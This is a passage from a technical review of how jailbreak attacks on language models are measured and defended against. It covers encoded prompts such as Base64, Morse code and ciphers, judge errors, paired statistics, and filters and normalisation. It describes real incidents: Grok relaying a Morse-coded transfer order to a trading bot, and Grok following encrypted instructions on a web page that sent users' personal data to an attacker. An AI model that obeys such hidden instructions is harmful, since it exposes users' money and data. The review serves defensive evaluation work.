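| Mistral 7B | DPO | 8% | 0.14% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 85.19% | 22.88% | 22.88% |

In the published figures, Base64 lowered the attack success rate on only one model, the DPO version of Zephyr. But some of the figures for plain prompts seem to be fractions rather than percentages. One success in 520 prompts is already 0.19%, so a rate of 0.001% is impossible. The paper's results for emotional blackmail give the rate for the same plain condition as 9% for Llama 2, 57% for Vicuna and 14% for the DPO version of Mistral.

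The significance tests also suggest that Vicuna's 0.57% should be 57%. The paper reports a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵ for this model. A simple comparison of 57% with 8% on 520 prompts gives a value of roughly that size, while comparing 0.57% with 8% gives about 10⁻⁹. With the units corrected, Base64 raised the ASR on four models and lowered it on three.

The instruction template mattered more than the encoding. When Machado and colleagues removed the template and kept Base64, the ASR fell to between zero and about 0.7% on every model, if the same correction applies. The SFT version of Zephyr fell from 96.15% to zero. The paper's tables do not compare these results with plain prompts that also lacked the template, so they do not show the effect of Base64 alone.

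Those near-zero rates could come from good refusals or from confusion. Confusion is quite likely in models of this size, since Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 in the pruning experiments. The study included no harmless encoded requests and no requests only to decode. Its template also made refusal and confusion harder to tell apart, because it gave the models one phrase for both not knowing the answer and declining to answer. In the paper's sample responses to one encoded prompt, the DPO version of Zephyr began with that phrase and then named the subject of the request, so it had evidently decoded at least part of it. Vicuna gave only the phrase, which fits either explanation, so its fall from 57% to 8% may have come from a failure to read the prompts.

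High rates are also ambiguous, because the judge may not have distinguished an answer to the encoded request from harmful text about something else. Three volunteers checked the judge by sorting 52 responses from one model into safe and unsafe. Their agreement with the judge was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.885, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But they rated only whether the content was safe, not whether it answered the encoded request. A model told to open with agreement could decode only the first few words of a request, invent the rest, and still receive a 5 from the judge.

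The SFT versions of Zephyr and Mistral addressed the request in the sample responses, so they could read at least some Base64, but the samples cover only one of the 520 prompts. An easy way to check the others would be to compare each response with its own request and with another request picked at random from the set. If the responses fitted the random requests almost as well, most of them would not be real answers.

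Machado and colleagues also used a second judge, LlamaGuard, but its results do not settle the matter because one set has probably ended up in the wrong table. The LlamaGuard table comparing Base64 with plain prompts matches the one for random character changes exactly on five of seven models and within two points on the other two. It also gives the DPO version of Zephyr an attack success rate of 61% with Base64, while another table gives 0.9% for what should be the same condition.

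The main statistical test was the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the ratings from two conditions together and checks whether one condition tends to rank higher. It uses the whole 1-to-5 scale, so it can detect a difference even when the ASR is unchanged, for example if many ratings move from 1 to 2. It treats the two sets of responses as unrelated samples, although the same 520 prompts produced both. The researchers used a paired test only with LlamaGuard.

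The results still support the broad conclusion that an attack success rate from a single prompt configuration is weak evidence of how a model behaves in others. They do not show which stage of the response changed.

### Errors by detectors and judges

The simplest detectors look for refusal phrases and count everything else as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that this method greatly exaggerated how well attacks worked. They tried to reproduce one of the translation results from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* and found that the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. An "empty jailbreak" is a response like these, which neither refuses nor helps.

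Their alternative, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. After rescaling the last two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal and a useless answer both score zero. The researchers compared several scoring methods with human labels on 1,361 responses. On average, matching refusal phrases scored responses 0.484 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. This method also ranked the attacks quite differently from people, with a rank correlation of −0.394, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. StrongREJECT was 0.012 too high and had a correlation of 0.846.

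Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks also make models less capable. To measure ability apart from willingness, they tested 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model without the usual refusals, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. The attacks that produced the fewest refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers in both tests. But the researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, so an encoding that merely confused a model would count as making it more willing. Confusion would also produce bad answers, so it could account for part of the pattern.

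The finding also depends partly on the models available in 2024. In later tests by Zhu and colleagues, losses were much smaller in stronger models. A strong model's response is less likely to be empty, but a detector still has to determine whether it is an answer.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the scoring method can still affect results. They translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages, sent them to three small open models, and counted a request as a success if its highest-scoring response passed. The attack success rate was 96.0% when they matched refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a Qwen3 judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. Translation ranked first among eight attack methods on the first two measures and last on the third.

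Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. This "decoding only" pattern accounted for most of the apparent success. The Qwen3 judge had no independent validation in this setting, so 2.7% may not be exactly right either.

Encoded prompts cause the same mistake. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, reports that encoded requests often lead a model to repeat or restate the request without answering it. A judge with ordinary instructions may count a repeated harmful request as harmful content and a repeated harmless question as a direct answer. The first error raises the attack success rate, and the second hides how often the model fails to help with harmless requests. The study added a clause about repetition to its judges' instructions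 to prevent both errors.

A response may itself be encoded. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a grading process that decodes such responses before scoring them. One language model reads the prompt, assesses whether the response probably needs decoding and writes instructions for decoding it. Another then decodes the response and is instructed not to add, remove or correct anything, because such changes could turn a useless answer into a useful one.

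Judge errors matter most when they differ between the two conditions. Let *π* be the true share of harmful responses, *s* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

Suppose 5% of responses are harmful whether or not the prompt is encoded, and the judge catches 90% of them. Responses to encoded prompts are often stranger, so suppose the judge wrongly flags 8% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for plain prompts. The measured rate of harmful responses is then 5.5% for plain prompts and 12.1% for encoded ones. The encoding seems to double the risk, but the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. Testers should therefore check a judge on responses to transformed prompts as well as plain ones.

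*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that such errors can be very common. Its dataset has human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five methods, including plain repeated requests and random character changes. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four automated judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining the judges was not enough to fix this, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed with each other but not with the human labels.

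This result applies to hard cases, because the researchers labelled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged. That left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right, which helps explain why the HarmBench classifier was close to chance here but nearly unbiased in the comparison by Souly and colleagues.

Even so, human labellers rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, but its own counts show that the two percentages are swapped.) The study suggests multiplying the measured ASR by this share, known as the judge's precision. In one comparison, this correction moved random character changes from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction removes false alarms but cannot account for harmful responses that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged ones. It also applies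 less to the original *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* results, since Hughes and colleagues had reviewed the flagged responses by hand.

### Comparing each prompt with itself

Once the scoring is sound, the tester has to decide whether the difference between responses to plain and transformed prompts is larger than chance would produce. Machado and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on attacks and safety and found any statistical tests in only four.

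Because each transformed prompt has its own baseline, the best comparison is within pairs. Here are invented results for 200 prompts, each sent once in each form:

| | Fails when transformed | Passes when transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at baseline | 10 | 4 |
| Passes at baseline | 20 | 166 |

The ASR is 7% at baseline (14 prompts) and 15% after the transformation (30 prompts). The 176 prompts with the same result both times reveal nothing about whether the transformation makes failure more or less likely. The evidence is in the other 24. If the transformation had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to fail in either form, so the tester would expect about 12 of each kind. McNemar's test measures how far the two numbers are apart:

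(20 − 4)² / (20 + 4) = 256 / 24 ≈ 10.67

If there were no real effect, a value this large would occur about once in 1,000 tests. An exact calculation, which is better for small counts, gives a probability of about 0.0015. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 14 failures with 30 would give a statistic of only 6.5 and a probability of about 0.01.

The size of the effect matters as well as its significance. The ASR rose by 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points. The evidence for the same rise would be much weaker if 60 prompts failed only when transformed and 44 only at baseline. The difference would still be 16 prompts, but the statistic would be 256 / 104, or about 2.5, which chance could easily produce. So many changes in both directions might mean that the target often responds differently to the same prompt. Sending the plain prompts twice and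 comparing the runs would show how many results change without any transformation.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Five paraphrases of each of 200 prompts give 1,000 pairs, but these are not independent, because paraphrases of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. The tester should first reduce the pairs to one result per original prompt or use a method that accounts for the grouping.

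A significant result shows that the form of the prompt affected the scores, but not that the encoding weakened the model's refusals. Confusion, an added instruction or a judge's mistakes could produce the same difference.

### Giving the baseline an equal number of tries

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about attack success rates rest on comparisons between unlike quantities. A common example is comparing the worst response across many variants of a prompt with a single response to the original. The model has more chances to fail on the variants, so its failure rate can be higher even if the transformation has no effect.

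Garak's settings can easily produce this imbalance. The scanner omits the original prompts by default. Even if the tester includes them, each request gets 25 tries in transformed form and five in its original form if a buff makes five variants and the tester keeps the default of five responses to each prompt. If every try has a 2% chance of drawing a harmful response, whatever its form, the formula for repeated tries gives a 40% chance of at least one harmful response for the variants and 10% for the original. The tester could correct this by running the originals separately with 25 responses each.

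Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating requests can raise the attack success rate (ASR) without any transformation. Llama 2 complied with none of their 50 plain requests when they asked each one once. They then asked each one 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software, and counted a request as a success if its selected response passed. The ASR was 100% when they checked for refusal phrases and 50% when they used the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Anyone who had compared 100 encodings of each request with a single plain attempt might have attributed the whole increase to the encodings.

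The number of tries can change which method ranks higher. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request reached 64%, while one that places it in layers of fiction reached 32%. But the rewriting method could draw up to 25 responses per request, and the fictional one only one. When each could draw at most five, the rewriting method reached 16% and the fictional one 66%. Nguyen and colleagues also cut the rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the entire reversal.

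Both forms of the prompt need the same judge and the same stopping rule, because every extra try is another chance for a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Running the plain prompt as many times as there are variants is less useful at temperature 0, where repeating a prompt usually returns much the same response. The tester would then be comparing 25 different variants with effectively one baseline try. A tester can instead use 25 light rewordings of the plain request as the baseline, or report the average rate over all the variants as well as the worst case.

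## Evidence from deployed systems and defences

Most of the experiments so far tested a model by itself. A deployed application usually checks the model's inputs and outputs, and may let the model use tools or spend money. Contests and incident reports give some evidence about these larger systems, but they lack the controls of a laboratory experiment.

### The SaTML contest

In a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, attackers tried to make chatbots reveal a secret string. The chatbots used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now old, and had three layers of defence: instructions to the model, a filter written in Python, and a filter that was itself a language model. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a thesis by one of the prize-winning attackers, sorts the successful attacks into four groups:

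| Group | How it gets past a filter | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The request looks like a piece of a program | Convert the formatting to a standard form first |
| Character codes | Numbers stand for letters | Decode the numbers first |
| Split words | The text appears in pieces | Join the pieces first |
| Misleading context | The request claims to be part of debugging or testing | Keep the system's instructions strictly separate from the user's text |

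In one example, GPT-3.5 gave its secret as 107, 100, 75, 71, 121, 113, which decode to "kdKGyq". In another, Llama 2 listed the six characters of its secret separately. A filter that searched the responses for the secret would have missed both.

Maloyan concludes that normalising the input neutralises the first three groups. However, in both of these examples the response is disguised, so a defence would have to normalise the output too. Garak's encoding buffs would not directly test for this weakness, because they encode only the prompt.

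In a controlled experiment on the contest data, the three layers together reduced the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%. No combination of filters stopped all four groups. The experiment measured the layers' combined effect, so it does not show how much each one contributed. With the thesis's usual 50 prompts per condition, a rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

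### Encoded instructions in deployed applications

In May 2026, an attacker used Morse code to take cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, a user of the social network X asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it on to Bankrbot, a trading bot. The decoded message was an instruction to send 3 billion DRB tokens to a particular wallet, and Bankrbot reportedly sent them. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. The bot's developer said 80% of the money had been returned, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

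The accounts differ on whether the attacker sent Grok's wallet the membership token that gave it wider rights to transfer money. The AI Incident Database reports that the attacker did, while The Insider's Russian news story *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that the attacker found the token there.

Morse code may have hidden the instruction from any filter on Grok's input, but Bankrbot received it in plain text. The more serious fault was that Bankrbot treated a public reply from Grok's account as permission to spend Grok's money. The case does not show that the encoding was necessary, because there was no plain English attempt for comparison.

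In a second case, from August 2026, a researcher demonstrated an attack on Grok. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how Rony Utevsky, of the security company Adversa, placed encrypted instructions and their key on a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them, sending the user's personal data to an address the attacker controlled. Researchers believe the filters missed the instructions because the filters scan input as fixed text without decrypting it. Grok was still vulnerable when the story appeared, although the researchers had reported the problem in June.

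These cases show that encoded instructions can work against real applications, but not how often they do. The contestants chose to take part and used methods they expected to succeed, so their success rate would be a poor guide to results for ordinary users or other attackers. Incident databases include only what someone notices and reports, and they rarely include failed attempts, so an attack that succeeded once in 100 attempts would leave the same record as one that succeeded once in a million. The number of reports doesn't measure frequency either, because the same incident can be reported many times. The Morse code theft alone appears in two databases and several news stories.

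### How normalisation works

For encoded text, normalisation might go like this:

1. Look for text that could be encoded, such as a long run of characters from the Base64 table.
2. Decode a copy and keep the original.
3. Discard the result if it is not readable text.
4. Send the original and any readable decoded version to the input filter.
5. Look for more encoding in the decoded version and repeat, up to a fixed limit.

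The third step matters because ordinary words can be valid Base64. The word "What" decodes to the letter Z followed by two bytes that are not readable text. If the decoded bytes were random, each would have a 95 in 256 chance of being a printable English character. The chance that *n* of them would all be printable is

(95/256)^*n*

That probability is about 5% for three bytes, but only about one in eight trillion for 30 bytes. A long string that decodes to readable text is therefore almost certainly encoded, while a short one is ambiguous. This test does not work for ROT13, because decoding any ordinary sentence with ROT13 just produces other letters, so the program has to check whether the result resembles a real language.

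The limit in the last step keeps the amount of work manageable. Ten decoders give ten possible results after one layer, 100 after two and 1,000 after three, for a total of 1,110. Discarding unreadable results removes most of these. The program also needs a size limit, because a small compressed file can expand to fill a computer's memory.

A team must also decide whether to block text that reaches the limit. Blocking it will also block some legitimate data, but letting it through means an attacker only has to add another layer.

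The order of the steps also matters. The first layer of defence in Maloyan's thesis removes stray characters, standardises letter case and corrects obvious typing errors. Doing this before decoding would destroy any Base64 in the prompt. The filter would then receive gibberish, while a model given the original prompt could still read the request.

### Where normalisation fails

Filters that block all encoded text are likely to raise false alarms in applications where people work with code or data. Email attachments, images embedded in web pages and login tokens often use Base64. A developer might legitimately paste a login token into a chat to ask why it has expired. A filter that blocks all encoded text would refuse this request, whereas one that decodes the text and judges the contents could allow it. Similarly, replacing Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters damages ordinary Russian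 text.

Normalisation with a fixed set of decoders also fails on schemes outside that set. For example, a prompt can teach the model a new alphabet, or supply an encrypted message with its key, as in the Grok demonstration. Developers could, however, write a program to look for keys.

Some attacks are already in plain language, so a filter has nothing to decode. Examples include a false claim that a request is part of a software test, and a harmful request rewritten in the past tense or as a poem. Changing the form of the text will not help much against these attacks, because the filter has to detect them by their meaning.

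### Recovering hidden text and checking it again

A language model can do the decoding instead of a fixed program, so it may handle forms that nobody anticipated. *Blind, Not Weak*, published in July 2026, tested this approach on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, two small open models that accept text and images. The test used 100 harmful requests in 11 forms. Five were text: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and program code. The other six placed the request in an image, for example as faint text or in a flowchart.

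The defence has four steps:

1. The target transcribes any text in the image.
2. The target restates the request in one or two plain sentences, without answering it.
3. A filter checks the restated request.
4. If the filter allows it, the target answers the original input.

A stricter version of the filter also checks the text as it was before step 2, and blocks the input if either text looks harmful.

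The attack success rate here is the share of requests for which at least one of the 11 forms drew a harmful response. This measure suits an attacker who can try every form. With the best filter alone, 66% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in at least one form. On average, a single form succeeded about a quarter as often.

To measure false refusals, the researchers used 300 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, each as text and as an image. The rates are therefore much higher than they would be for ordinary use, and Qwen2.5-VL refused 25.8% of these prompts without any defence. Each cell below gives its attack success rate, then its rate of false refusals:

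| Filter | Filter alone | With restating | With restating and the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% / 48.2% | 68% / 62.3% | 43% / 83.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% / 49.3% | 68% / 62.0% | 50% / 83.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% / 65.2% | 71% / 59.2% | 63% / 84.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% / 29.0% | 78% / 33.2% | 49% / 35.5% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% / 44.3% | 81% / 47.2% | 58% / 61.8% |

Without a defence, the attack success rate was 89%. The extra check reduced it for every filter, but usually caused many more refusals of harmless requests. With Llama Guard 3, it added few false refusals, but about half of the harmful requests still succeeded. Across the two targets, none of the 30 configurations had both an attack success rate of 40% or less and a false refusal rate below 70%. The defence also needed 2.2 times as many calls to the target as a filter alone, and took 1.9 times as long.

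Restating made the Llama Guard 3 filter less effective because it missed more of the requests hidden in program code. It blocked 94% of these in their original form but only 21% after restating. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL's restatement described the programming exercise but left out the harmful request inside it. A normaliser should therefore give the filter both the original and the decoded text.

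The program code form strongly affects the overall results. When all 11 forms were included, restating did not produce a statistically significant improvement in any of the ten combinations of filter and target, while the extra check produced one in eight of them. When program code was excluded, restating helped significantly in nine combinations and the extra check in only two. An application that never accepts code might therefore get most of its benefit from restating.

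The wording of the defence's own instructions also affects its results. In a test with nine of the forms, one rewording reduced WildGuard's attack success rate from 45% to 28% but raised false refusals from 63.5% to 78.5%. The rewording mainly made the filter stricter, since it blocked 23 percentage points more of the harmless prompts and only 13 points more of the harmful ones.

### What the audit found

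The researchers also decoded 120 of the Base64 messages, and all of them matched the original requests character for character. The classical Chinese versions were less reliable. GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote them, refused to translate 26 of the 100 requests, and 24 of another 100 in a repeat. In those cases the target received a refusal instead of a request, so the attack could only count as a failure.

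This made the defences look slightly better than they were. When the researchers excluded classical Chinese to estimate the effect, the overall attack success rates changed by no more than six percentage points.

The Base64 messages preserved the original text, but the target models could not read them. Neither model restated any of them correctly, and only 1% drew a harmful response from Qwen2.5-VL without a defence. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how well restating would protect a model that reads Base64 fluently. An ordinary program recovered every message, so it is the better decoder for a standard encoding like this.

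### How far the image results apply to text

The largest gains in the study came from images, because a text-only filter receives text prompts but not the words written in an image. After Qwen2.5-VL transcribed the images, WildGuard blocked 92% of the harmful ones, up from 9%, but also 69% of the harmless ones, up from none. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the harmful images and only 9 points more of the harmless ones, so the increase in wrongly blocked images depends heavily on the filter.

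A text filter does receive encoded text, although it may be unable to read it. The results for the five text forms are therefore a better guide to what a text application could expect. These are the attack success rates on Qwen2.5-VL with WildGuard:

| Form | Filter alone | With restating |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 12% | 1% |
| Formal logic | 14% | 4% |
| Classical Chinese | 10% | 8% |
| Base64 | 1% | 1% |
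| Program code | 45% | 46% |

Restating helped with mathematical notation but did little for the other forms. With WildGuard, restating raised false refusals of images from 17% to 57% but lowered false refusals of text from 79% to 68%, perhaps because the plainer wording looked less suspicious. A text application might therefore gain less protection than the image results suggest, but also refuse fewer harmless requests. Both target models were small, so larger ones could behave differently.

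### Paraphrasing and voting

Some defences transform the input. SmoothLLM, from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and sends them all to the model. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority. It was designed to stop attacks that use optimised strings of characters, which often fail when a few characters change. SemanticSmooth also uses a majority vote, but it paraphrases or summarises the prompt instead of changing random characters.

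Voting helps only if most of the altered copies draw safe responses. Suppose each of five copies independently has a probability *q* of drawing a harmful response. The probability that at least three do is

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

If *q* is 30%, the vote lowers the risk to about 16%, but if *q* is 70%, it raises the risk to about 84%.

Small character changes may leave most of an encoded request intact. Changing one character of a Base64 string damages only one or two characters of the decoded text. If a defence changed four of the 40 characters in the encoded question about France, at least 22 of the 30 decoded characters would survive, and a capable model might guess the rest. The later *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* experiments also showed that random changes can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, so using them as a defence does not always make a prompt safer.

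*Blind, Not Weak* tested SemanticSmooth with five summaries per prompt. The defence reduced the attack success rate only from 89% to 81% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 94% to 83% on InternVL3. Doubling the number of summaries did not help. It had the advantage of causing almost no extra false refusals. In an earlier sample of harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-VL refused 24% with the defence and 26% without it. But each prompt required writing five summaries and getting five responses from the target.

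The overall change was small, but the effect differed widely between forms. Summarising destroyed the structure of the program code attacks, whose success rate fell from 59% to 2%. But the rate rose from 26% to 42% for formal logic and from 1% to 10% for Base64. The researchers suspect that voting over several phrasings sometimes lets an attack succeed where a single attempt would fail. For Base64, the separate model that wrote the summaries may also have decoded some requests and passed them to the target in plain language.

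SemanticSmooth worked best on the attacks that restating handled worst, so the researchers combined the two. Adding it to WildGuard with restating and the extra check reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-VL to 30%, the lowest in the study, while false refusals stayed at 84%. This result comes from one filter and one target, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

Their audit also found a mistake in the original test of SemanticSmooth. The test had given the defence the plain version of each request, which a deployed defence would not have. Correcting this raised the attack success rate against the combined defence from 21% to 30%.

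### Training on transformed examples

Developers can train a model to respond properly to transformed prompts. In the past-tense experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training protected the model against new past-tense requests, but also made it refuse many more harmless requests. The result does not show that the protection would extend to Base64 or another style.

A different method trains the model to respond consistently. If *x* is a prompt and *x*′ its transformed version, developers can add a penalty to the usual training loss:

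total loss = usual loss + *λ* × *D*(*p*(· | *x*), *p*(· | *x*′))

Here *D* measures how much the model's probabilities for its next words differ between the two prompts, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. If the model refuses the plain prompt, the penalty pushes it to refuse the transformed one too. The penalty alone can't make a model safe, because a model that complied with both versions would also be consistent.

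The training data should include harmless transformed prompts with helpful answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything in an unusual form. Training takes extra work at the start, but unlike paraphrasing or a separate filter, it adds no extra calls when the model answers a prompt.

### Checking inputs and outputs together

All five filters in *Blind, Not Weak* check only the input. An output filter can catch attacks that they miss, even if it could not decode the prompt itself, because a model often decodes a request and then answers it in plain language.

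Checking the prompt and response together works better than checking them separately when the response is also disguised. The list 107, 100, 75, 71, 121, 113 looks harmless by itself, but it is plainly a leak if the prompt asked for the secret as character codes. Separate input and output filters probably miss some of the same attacks, because the same unfamiliar encoding can defeat both. If an input filter misses 20% of attacks and an output filter misses 10%, together they will probably miss more than the 2% expected if their mistakes were independent.

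The SaTML results show that layered filters can help a great deal without stopping every attack, but the results do not include a false-refusal rate. Even strong filters can fail, as when complex ciphers got past Anthropic's latest filter in the tests on Claude models.

A filter that is itself a language model can also be manipulated by the text it checks. Maloyan tested this on models used as judges, with an automated attack that repeatedly altered and paraphrased its text. The attack counted as successful if it changed the judge's preference or moved its score by at least two points. It succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable model. Several defences reduced this rate:

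| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reject text that a language model finds improbable | 58.4% |
| Filter out instructions | 63.7% |
| Moderate the content | 67.5% |
| All three | 42.1% |
| Majority vote of five different models | 26.8% |
| Majority vote of seven different models | 19.3% |

Voting among different kinds of models worked best, probably because they make different mistakes, but it needs five or seven judgements instead of one. Rejecting improbable text would also be awkward in an application that handles encoded data, because legitimate Base64 is improbable too.

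A team can also limit the damage from a successful attack on an application that can take actions. Maloyan's AttestMCP allows an agent to use only the tools approved for its current session and checks that nobody has altered its messages, which adds less than 0.1 milliseconds to each call. On 847 test scenarios, AttestMCP and several related defences reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. A spending limit could have helped Bankrbot, because it would apply whether or not the system recognised the Morse code.

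### Testing again after a fix

Suppose a scan finds that an application answers harmful requests in Base64, and the team adds a decoder to its input filter. A useful retest would include:

- the prompts that failed before, in plain text and in Base64
- new harmful requests in Base64, which the team did not use when designing the fix
- harmless Base64, including real data of the kind that customers send
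- other transformations, such as hexadecimal and Base64 inside Base64.

The first group shows whether the team fixed the known fault, and the second shows whether the fix works beyond the original examples. The harmless data shows whether the filter now blocks legitimate work. If the application still fails on hexadecimal, the team may have fixed only how it handles one encoding, rather than the general weakness.

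The team should rerun these tests whenever the application changes. Bankr had once prevented its bot from acting on Grok's replies, but according to The Insider, the latest version of the bot lacked this protection. The company restored it only after the Morse code theft. A test that sent the bot a harmless transfer instruction from Grok's account could have revealed the omission.

*Blind, Not Weak* repeated its main experiment on 100 requests not used during development. None of the 32 comparisons with the original results showed a significant difference after correction. This is good evidence that the defence was not merely fitted to the first 100 requests, but it does not show how the defence would perform on forms other than the eleven tested.

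Passing many tests with one transformation doesn't show that an application is robust to others. If an application has no failures in 300 independent tests, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence. But if all 300 prompts used Base64, the result doesn't show how the application handles a cipher taught within the prompt. More Base64 tests would only make the Base64 estimate more precise.

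Mathematical guarantees have a similar restriction. Maloyan proves that, for a system that makes a fixed decision about each input and never fails on unaltered ones,

*V* ≤ 1 − *R*

where *V* is its vulnerability to attack and *R* is the expected probability that its decision stays the same after a small change to the input. A system with *R* = 98% would have a vulnerability of at most 2%. However, the proof covers only attacks that stay within the range of small changes used to define *R*. Base64 replaces nearly every character of a prompt, so it falls outside any such range.

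Attackers can also adapt to the defence. *Blind, Not Weak* tested this by giving an attacking model a description of the defence and up to eight chances to rewrite each request, with feedback on whether the last version had been refused. The attacker obtained harmful answers to 38 of 100 requests when the defence used restating, and to 25 when it also used the extra check. Many of the other rewrites got an answer only because they had dropped the harmful part of the request. The rewrites that obtained harmful answers would not appear in any fixed list of transformations, because the attacker wrote them in response to this defence.
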